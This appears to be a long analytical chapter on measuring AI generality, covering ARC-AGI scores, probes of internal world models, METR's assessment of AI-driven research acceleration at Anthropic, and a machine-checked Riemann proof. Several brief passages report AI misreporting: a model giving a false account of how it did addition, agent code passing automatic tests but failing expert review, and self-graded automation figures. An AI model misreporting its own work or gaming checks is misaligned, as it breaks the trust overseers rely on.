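*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can apply the same rule repeatedly. It uses software to generate 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best of eight open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the test grids right but solved all ten for only 23% of the puzzles. If its errors had been scattered at random, it would have solved all ten about 1% of the time, so it could evidently apply some rules reliably. For another 70% of the puzzles, it got some grids right and others wrong, even though all ten grids in a puzzle follow the same rule.

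Mondorf and colleagues also trained a network with only 18 million parameters on these puzzles alone. When it was given three examples of each puzzle, it solved all ten test grids for 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so for 58%, more than any of the language models had with three. This illustrates Chollet's argument that enough practice can make up for inefficient learning.

Neither study tested the models that now score above 90% on ARC-AGI-2, so the share of unintended rules may have fallen since. *PotARCin* (2026), also from Mitchell's group, could be used to check. It tests five uses of each rule instead of only requiring the next grid, and it includes 50 new handmade puzzles that are not in the public collection.

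### Why the scores rose so fast

Training on similar tasks probably explains part of the rise. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could do this without seeing any private puzzle. A model invents puzzles in the same style, solves them and checks the solutions, and the developer trains it on the successful reasoning. After millions of puzzles, little in the private set would be new to it. The foundation believes something like this happened with the first two versions, intentionally or not. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used ARC's number code for colours in its reasoning although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code.

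The same suspicion applies to the games, because Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after their format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. But it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on that type of game, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

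Some current models also show that skill on one version of ARC-AGI can carry over poorly to the next. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% and 5.8%. The squared penalty exaggerates the gap, and a different harness might narrow it. Still, neither model has the general ability to learn new rules that its high score on the grid puzzles might suggest.

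More computation per question raised scores on the earlier versions. The o3 preview scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 at low effort and 88% at high effort. In late 2025, according to an ARC Prize text reposted by Longterm Wiki, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 per puzzle, while a system that the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% at $30 per puzzle.

It is a weaker explanation for Astra's result. In the Standard harness, raising Astra's effort from low to maximum increased its score from 17.5% to 62.7% and cut the total cost from about $38,000 to $26,000, presumably because a model that understands a game needs fewer turns. In the adapter, Astra scored above 96% at every effort setting. Its best runs still cost about $475 per game in the Standard harness and $342 in the adapter, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses.

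The best evidence that Astra has a general ability to learn is how few moves it needed. In the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even when it won. In another set-up, which let Astra write code, it built a program to navigate a maze-like game, added rules for combat and then for moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. Whatever its training included, Astra had to work out the rules of each private game while playing.

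The number of moves measures only part of what Chollet defined, because his definition also takes account of experience before the test. A model that had practised on a million invented games would get the same score as one that had never seen any, if both made the same moves. People also bring years of experience to the games, but the companies publish too little about how they train their models for anyone to compare the two. The scores therefore show that Astra can learn new turn-based games quickly. A fair test of whether it learns other things as quickly would need a format that no laboratory had seen before training its model.

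### The claims that AGI had arrived

After Astra's release, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's Greg Brockman called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society, which has a conference and journal on the subject, notes that neither statement included a definition of AGI or a test for it.

It therefore compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. It found none that is generally accepted, and several have never been tried on Astra. For the imitation game, it had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. The comparison also included ten tasks chosen by Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would accept success on eight as strong evidence of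 generality.

Astra scores much lower on other tests. OpenAI reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with everything OpenAI has announced. A different, unreleased model produced the company's proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and Astra only helped to formalize and check it.

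ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but writes that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had said at the test's launch that a top score would not prove AGI, so this standard is not new. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The games cover a small part of that, since their rules never change and each has a definite way to win. People who completed a game typically took about eight minutes.

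## Evidence from inside the models

A score records what a model answered but not how it got there. Suppose two taxi drivers never take a wrong turn, one because he has learned the street map and the other because he has memorized the turns for every common trip. A passenger can't tell them apart until a street is closed. A model's skill will carry over to new work only if its method still works there, so some researchers look for that method inside the network. Richens and Everitt's theorem about robust agents does not settle what any particular network has learned.

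### Probes and edits

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, the network's activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some fact from those numbers, such as which street corner a taxi has reached. A linear probe gives each possible answer *k* a score and picks the highest:

*sₖ* = *wₖ* · *h* + *bₖ*

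Here *h* is the list of activations, and the weights *wₖ* and *bₖ* come from training. If the probe is right on examples outside its training data, the activations contain the fact in a form that is easy to extract.

A probe may recover a fact from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use that fact. A more complicated probe might even compute the fact on its own from other information in the activations.

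An intervention deals with both problems. The researcher leaves the input alone, edits the activations so that they represent a different fact, and checks whether the output changes to match. If the network then picks a turn that is legal at the new corner but not at the old one, it was using its representation of position to choose. This is Pearl's do-operator applied to a network. The researcher also makes random edits of the same size as a control, since any large disturbance might change the output.

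### A board inside a list of moves

The best-known evidence comes from Othello, a board game in which players place discs on an 8 by 8 board and turn over any enemy discs they trap. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to continue lists of moves. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board, but its moves were nearly always legal.

A probe could read the position of the discs from the network's activations with high accuracy. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed accordingly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes this as confirmation that the network's representation of the board had a causal role. A network that had stored only which moves tend to follow which would have no such representation to edit.

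At first, only a non-linear probe could recover the Othello board from the network's activations. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that earlier linear probes had failed because they labelled discs as black or white, while the network recorded them as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move. A linear probe worked with those labels, and simple addition and subtraction on the activations was enough to control the network's moves. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks some knowledge, because the network may store that knowledge in a different form from the one the researcher tested. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later tested seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that they too learned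 the board layout.

### The taxi model and its map

The share of legal moves a model makes is a poor measure of how well it tracks the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns and 1,000 rows. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are so rarely full.

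"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposed a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same corner and have the same destination, any directions that are legal after one are legal after the other. The paper's compression score measures how closely a model's output follows this rule, and a perfect map scores 1. Each network was trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan that followed shortest routes, slightly varied shortest routes or random wandering. The researchers also forced random detours on the networks.

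| Training routes | Compression score | Valid routes, no detours | 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 10% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Varied shortest | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

All three networks chose a legal next turn almost every time, and a probe found the taxi's location in at least 91% of cases. But the two that had learned efficient routes failed once detours became common. The researchers also reconstructed a street map from the random-route network's directions. It contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. When they added random mistakes to correct directions at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan, so random mistakes did not seem to explain the false streets and flyovers.

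Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside the random-route network. Probes identified 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy, and other tests recovered most of the streets between them. In 200 trials, the researchers changed the position encoded in the network's activations to a corner next to the destination. The network chose the right turn from the new corner 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used the activations for random corners. They also found that the network stores the direction of the destination. Without this information, its routes still followed real streets but rarely reached distant destinations.

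So the network has a map but sometimes misidentifies its position on it. It stores more than 4,500 intersections in lists of only 1,600 numbers, so their representations overlap. On long, unusual trips, the signal for the true intersection weakens and the signal for another can dominate. The network then makes a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. Continually strengthening the correct signal raised the share of fully legal routes from 91.5% to 97.3% and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69.

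This corrects Vafa's group on the random-route network, but not on the other two. In those, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13% and 17% of intersections with the same accuracy, and they recovered less than a quarter of the streets. The detour test correctly showed that all three networks were fragile, but it could not distinguish the one that had a map from the two that mostly did not, a difference that matters to anyone trying to repair them.

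Vafa's group also gave language models a logic puzzle about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression, meaning it often judged the same next statement differently after two sets of clues that allowed the same seatings. The taxi result is a reason not to conclude from this that GPT-4 had no coherent picture of the seats. But it applied whatever picture it had inconsistently, which would be a problem for users whether or not that picture was coherent.

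### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' paths from the shape of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those paths with a law of force:

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the force law. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of positions, and its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' next positions.

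They then trained it a little further to predict forces. If it already used something like Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough. Its predictions were poor, even for our own solar system. A program that searched for the formula that best described the predictions found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

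That comparison was somewhat unfair. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, which the network could not have worked out from the positions because it hardly affects the planet's path around a much heavier sun. Acceleration would have been a better target. But a network that used Newton's law should still have predicted forces that fall with the square of the distance, and three of the five formulas leave distance out.

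In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The tokens for neighbouring bins started out unrelated, and the network never fully learned which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues instead gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers, used a simpler set of orbits, and added noise during training to keep small errors from growing.

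Their network still did not find Newton's law when it could see the last 100 positions. Probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well, as if the network were continuing a curve. When it could see only two positions, the pattern reversed, and a probe for the force explained 99.9% of its variation. The mathematics suggests why. For a short time step Δ*t*,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)²

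The network can't fit an ellipse to only two positions, so it has to compute the acceleration. Liu and colleagues used probes and did not test whether editing the network's representation of the force changed its prediction, but it is hard to see how the network could have predicted so well without using the force.

The network with 100 positions predicted more accurately, so training for accuracy alone would have favoured Kepler's method. The researchers got Newton's by imposing a limit they chose because they already knew the law. An AI system looking for an unknown law would not have that guidance. But people with general training have, like Kepler, often predicted well without knowing the underlying law, and the network in these experiments had not been trained on physics texts.

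### Steps that a model does not write down

These networks each learned one tiny world, but Anthropic has also traced computations in its own commercial models. Its 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* found hidden multi-step reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026) mentions. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model used an intermediate step that represented Texas, which a memorized link from Dallas directly to Austin would not require. When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento.

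The study also traced how the model added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Its account probably came from the many explanations of addition in its training text. This is a problem for experiments that judge a model's understanding by asking it to explain itself, such as Beger and colleagues' work with the grid puzzles. A model may state the intended rule after using a different one, or use the intended rule but describe it badly.

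In July 2026 Anthropic published a study of what its models can put into words, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its activity available for speech and deliberate reasoning while the rest runs automatically. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens, which measures how each internal activation affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts, to identify the concepts the model is "poised to verbalize".

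Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place these concepts in a band of intermediate layers. The two neuroscientists discussed Anthropic's work with one of its authors while Anthropic was still revising it, partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is therefore well informed, but it is not a separate replication.

Such a lens could help check whether a model has considered something it does not mention, such as the workers' ages in the factory solvent case. It would help less with processes that never take a form close to words, which may well include the two paths for addition.

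### Does renaming destroy information?

Caliper found that language models often do worse on causal questions when symbols replace the variable names. In *Vernier*, Yu (2026) asks why. The model might lose information it needs once the names are gone, or it might still have the information but fail to read it out correctly, which Yu calls misalignment.

Yu trained small add-ons to several open-weight models on 1,500 CLadder questions, each in its original and renamed form. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on 200 other questions rose from 62.5% to 86.8% on the originals and from 54.5% to 89.3% on the renamed ones. These gains alone are weak evidence of causal reasoning, since Clarke and colleagues got similar gains from training on CLadder and suspected that their models had learned shortcuts. Yu also found that the gap between original and renamed questions before training was small on larger samples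 and could have been due to chance.

The same add-on, which had not been trained on CRASS, cut the gap on that benchmark from 34 points to about 25. This result is better evidence that some of the missing accuracy was recoverable, although most of the gap remained.

In the main intervention, Yu copied the last token's activations, about four-fifths of the way through the layers, from the original version of a question into the same position in the renamed version. Qwen2.5-7B then repeated its answer to the original question in 97% of cases, compared with 68.5% when the activations came from an unrelated question.

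This shows that those activations control the answer. It doesn't decide between the two explanations, because the copied activations carry information from the original question. By that layer they may already encode a yes or no, in which case copying them would just copy the answer. A probe supports misalignment more directly. Yu trained it to recognize which family of names a question used, then applied it to renamed questions. Its accuracy rose from 48% before the add-on to 69.5% after, so the training had not closed the gap by erasing the story. But other words in a question can also reveal the story, as "ringing" suggests an alarm, and identifying a story is much easier than calculating a causal effect.

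Yu fitted several general rules for converting the activations of renamed questions into those of the originals, but none closed the gap on the causal tests. If misalignment is the right explanation, the misreading seems to differ from one question to the next. The tests covered only models with at most 32 billion parameters, which had to answer immediately, and the method failed on some of the smaller ones. The results are therefore weak evidence about leading models that can reason in writing before they answer.

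### From a mechanism to its reach

A good intervention can show how a network produced an answer in the cases examined, but not that the network will use the same mechanism elsewhere. Vafa's group gave networks that had learned Othello new tasks that depended on the board, such as deciding which colour had more discs. The networks tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. On a measure of whether a network gives the same answer for two games that reach the same board, a trained transformer scored 0.70 and an untrained one 0.71. The networks did not use the board as the basis for learning the new tasks, even though it had been useful for predicting moves.

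Even within one task, a mechanism can fail in situations that were rare in training. The taxi network's position signal was weakest when it had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Such situations made up 0.1% of cases like those in its training and 5.4% of cases in the harder test. Someone who examined only ordinary trips would have found an excellent map and missed this weakness. Studying the mechanism did help explain the later failures, and a weak position signal might help predict a wrong turn.

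The researchers could do all this because they had the correct map of Manhattan. Liu and colleagues point out that probing requires knowing what to look for. To check whether a model had correctly worked out how a new solvent affects factory workers, researchers would need to already know the answer or test the model's prediction in the factory.

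## How the systems do at real research and mathematics

Researchers can also watch AI systems do the kind of work the forecasts are about. Real research projects are long and loosely specified, and their answers haven't been published. Most benchmarks, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, use self-contained tasks whose results are easy to verify. But observations of real work usually lack a control. A laboratory that makes faster progress after adopting AI may also have hired more people or bought more chips. The companies also own most of the data and decide how much of it to publish.

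Controlled trials are possible but have become harder to run. In a randomized trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools were making them faster (METR, 2025). METR started a larger trial with newer tools that August, but many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues think this probably made the measured benefit too small (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026). METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, so nobody could tell how long each task had taken.

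### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR then examined a company's records instead. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small team studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and it reported its findings in November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and internal surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team did not try the unreleased models itself. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

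METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The estimate depends heavily on the analysis. The table combines METR's figures, as Mowshowitz quotes them, with others from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report.

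| Analysis | Recent pace compared with earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own figure, published with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times |
| METR's main analysis, with newer unreleased models added | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

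Brinsa explains that the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from different assumptions about how difficult the test questions are. An index has to treat a rise from 90% to 95% on a test as either a bigger or a smaller step than a rise from 50% to 55%, and that choice can make the same results look like steady progress or acceleration. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. At the low end of the wider range, 1.1, there would have been hardly any acceleration.

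Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make its recent pace look faster by comparison. Including other companies' models, which gives the figure of 1.4, reduces that problem. But it would also hide a speed-up that happened only at Anthropic, so 1.4 isn't necessarily a better estimate for Anthropic itself.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other causes played a larger part in late 2025. Brinsa reports that one employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

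Outsiders cannot check the 80%. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. His reason is plausible, but the public still has to rely on METR for the cause of the acceleration. Even the acceleration is hard to see from outside. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at released models could argue that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos, and that the rate was otherwise unchanged.

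All of METR's estimates concern well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that progress may be accelerating less, or not at all, on "messy" tasks that are harder to define. METR's finding is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster on well-specified tasks, but it can't show that they are improving equally fast at deciding what to research.

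### Has AI by itself doubled the pace?

Anthropic's accounts were more cautious. In its public risk report in August, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling due to AI in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document it published with the model. Mowshowitz gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

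The system card and METR's assessment do not necessarily conflict, because METR's 1.9 includes every cause of the acceleration. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, its contribution alone would raise the pace to

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

times the old rate. For AI alone to have doubled the pace, the total would have to be 2.25, which is well within METR's interval. The public evidence therefore cannot settle whether AI has doubled Anthropic's pace.

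The answer matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes thresholds for this kind of acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the company has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It finds it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, but agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

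Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal polls in October, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, about double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions. The developers who felt faster while working more slowly are another reason to doubt the employees' figures.

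But even if the employees were right, Anthropic would not be advancing 12 times as fast. In the earlier example based on Greenblatt's estimate, the overall speedup would be limited to about 1.7 times because AI engineers cannot speed up some of the work, such as waiting for experiments to run.

Such work could still become faster. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study. The finding counts in favour of the feedback step in the laboratories' forecasts.

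### What Anthropic and OpenAI count

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning it does the work under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so a model that overrated Claude's part in a project would inflate the index.

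Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from this trend, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to full automation by the end of that year. The extrapolation rests on six months of data and assumes that the remaining work is not much harder to automate, though a company would normally automate the easy parts first. Staff told METR that most of the speed-up came from AI assisting people. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A junior researcher could lead a quarter of a laboratory's projects without being able to choose what it should work on next.

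According to OpenAI figures reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the company's agents completed successfully. This percentage leaves out failed tasks, so if agents succeeded at 80 of 100 tasks, they would have completed fewer than 40 alone. It also isn't directly comparable with a METR time horizon, because nobody helps the model in METR's tests.

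An agent that needs help can still save a researcher most of a day, but how much help it needs matters for forecasts of AI that works alone for weeks. If each half-day of work independently had a 50% chance of requiring human help, an agent would complete a five-day week unaided about once in a thousand attempts. Real problems are not fully independent, but the example shows why an agent that succeeds at afternoon-long tasks may not be able to do a week of research alone.

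### Research that people have to judge

Neither company's figure measures the quality of the finished research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested this independently. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

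Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training. But there were only two cases, and the judges had already answered the questions themselves, so they may have judged the agents' answers by how closely they resembled their own. Newer models might also do better. Still, the result fits an older one from METR's work with software developers. There, an AI agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a METR reviewer's manual inspection. In both studies, the systems did much better at the parts of the job that a computer could check than at satisfying an expert.

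### A machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics avoids much of this difficulty because a computer can check a complete proof. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that allows this kind of checking. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, so not all 722 can be counted as established results.

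The clearest result came in November. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. When *s* is greater than 1, the function is

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Mathematicians extend the Riemann zeta function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The Riemann hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood cases, the function equals zero only where the real part is one half.

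This matters because the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. Near a large number *t*, roughly one number in ln *t* is prime. Adding up these proportions gives an estimate, li(*x*), of *N*(*x*), the number of primes up to *x*. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then for every *x* of at least 2,657,

|*N*(*x*) − li(*x*)| < √*x* × ln *x* / (8π)

There are 78,498 primes up to one million, and the estimate is about 78,628. The error of 130 is within the formula's limit of about 550. Checking examples like this cannot prove the Riemann hypothesis, because a proof has to cover all the relevant zeros, as IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) points out.

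Alpöge released a four-page note instead of an ordinary paper, along with about 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than anyone could read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks the logic against a few basic axioms. Lean is an ordinary program that applies fixed rules, so an argument from Claude that merely sounds right will not pass.

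A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published his own checks, and unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, describes his results. Together, the checks covered the main ways a program could accept a worthless proof.

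| What could have gone wrong | What the checkers found |
|---|---|
| The code proves an easier statement than the real hypothesis | The statement matches the definition that Mathlib already contained |
| The proof assumes something that nobody has proved | The five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Lean's kernel has a bug | Several separately written checkers also accepted the proof |
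| The files contain code that interferes with the check | An exported copy that could not run such code also passed |

One of the other checkers, lean4lean, initially stopped on five of the 175,187 files because they needed more steps than it allowed. All five passed after Sutherland raised the limit, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

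There is now very little doubt that the theorem is true. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, none of which could have happened in two days. The checked work also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not for every function to which mathematicians have extended the conjecture.

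A computer can confirm the proof without helping mathematicians understand it, which will take longer. Alpöge admits that he does not yet follow every argument in it, and Rubinstein has published a draft explanation to help other mathematicians. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile expects a proof that is both correct and understood to connect branches of mathematics whose links are only partly known, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

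### How much of the proof was Claude's?

Lean can check that a proof is correct, but it can't show who came up with the ideas. The account of how Alpöge and Claude worked together comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that sells Claude, and his announcement did not name the version he used. According to HeadTopics, serious work on the proof began on 6 October. He tried several approaches before combining several methods on 15 November, and he reached the generalized version the next day. He says that he set the direction but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof uses a chain of theta lifts, operations that carry certain functions from one mathematical setting to another. According to IBTimes UK, Alpöge credits Claude with, among other things, proposing that the length of the chain be the square root of a quantity *X*.

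Even if Alpöge gave Claude too much credit, Claude must have done a great deal of the work. He acknowledges limited mastery of some of the mathematics in the proof, and one person could hardly have written 17 million lines of code in six weeks. Claude also could not have memorized the proof, because nobody had found one before. Memorization was a possible explanation for the scores on old contest problems, whose solutions were already public. The result is hard to reconcile with the view that language models can only recite or lightly rearrange what they have read.

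It is weaker evidence that Claude could have done the work alone. Alpöge is a specialist who could recognize a promising direction, and his choices may have saved Claude from months of useless work. To find out how much his choices mattered, someone would have to give Claude other open problems without an expert guiding it and publish the failures as well as the successes.

### Where no program can mark the answer

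Lean confirmed the final result, but it also rejected invalid steps along the way, so Claude could correct them before building on them. Even one mistake per million lines would have meant about 17 mistakes in 17 million lines, and a single mistake can ruin a proof. Error-catching software made a similar difference in the million-move Tower of Hanoi experiment. The Riemann proof therefore shows how well a model can reason over a very long task when a reliable checker catches its mistakes.

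Lean could check whether a step was valid, but not whether it would lead to a proof, so finding the proof also took judgement, from Claude, Alpöge or both. In mathematics, though, a bad choice wastes only time and computing power, so a system can make up for poor judgement by trying more ideas. Suppose an expert's ideas work 30% of the time and a model's only 5%. If the model can test ten independent ideas, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

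The same thing may be happening in AI research. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI help they now try far more. This supports the laboratories' argument about feedback, because AI can speed up research before it has a good researcher's taste. But this works only while experiments are cheap and their results are clear, and no company can afford to train its largest model ten times to compare ten ideas.

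Outside computing, experiments are often slower and can hurt people. At the factory with the unstudied solvent, a trial might take months and expose more workers to harm. Testing ten poor ideas would be a bad substitute for thinking of the right comparison, and the results could still be ambiguous if workers changed jobs or forgot to report symptoms. Success in mathematics may carry over to some of this work, because a model that has learned to look for counterexamples and abandon failed approaches might do the same when it reads illness records. The rejected papers are slight evidence against assuming this, and METR's caveat about messy tasks leaves the question open.

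Lean could help with part of the problem. If age is the only thing that affects both who handles the solvent and who falls ill, comparing workers of the same age shows the solvent's effect. A model could write that argument in Lean, and the kernel would confirm that the conclusion follows from the assumption, but not that the assumption is true. If the night shift handled most of the solvent and also fell ill more often from lack of sleep, the proof would still pass every check, and managers would wrongly blame the solvent unless someone looked at who worked at night.

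## How stated obstacles have been tracked

Critics of near-term AGI forecasts often name an ability that AI systems lack and argue that more computing power will not provide it. Anyone can check such a claim later if it includes a name, a date, a test, a pass mark and a judge. For the Riemann hypothesis, Lean's kernel was an impartial judge. Claims about what AI will never do rarely have a judge, and many do not define success.

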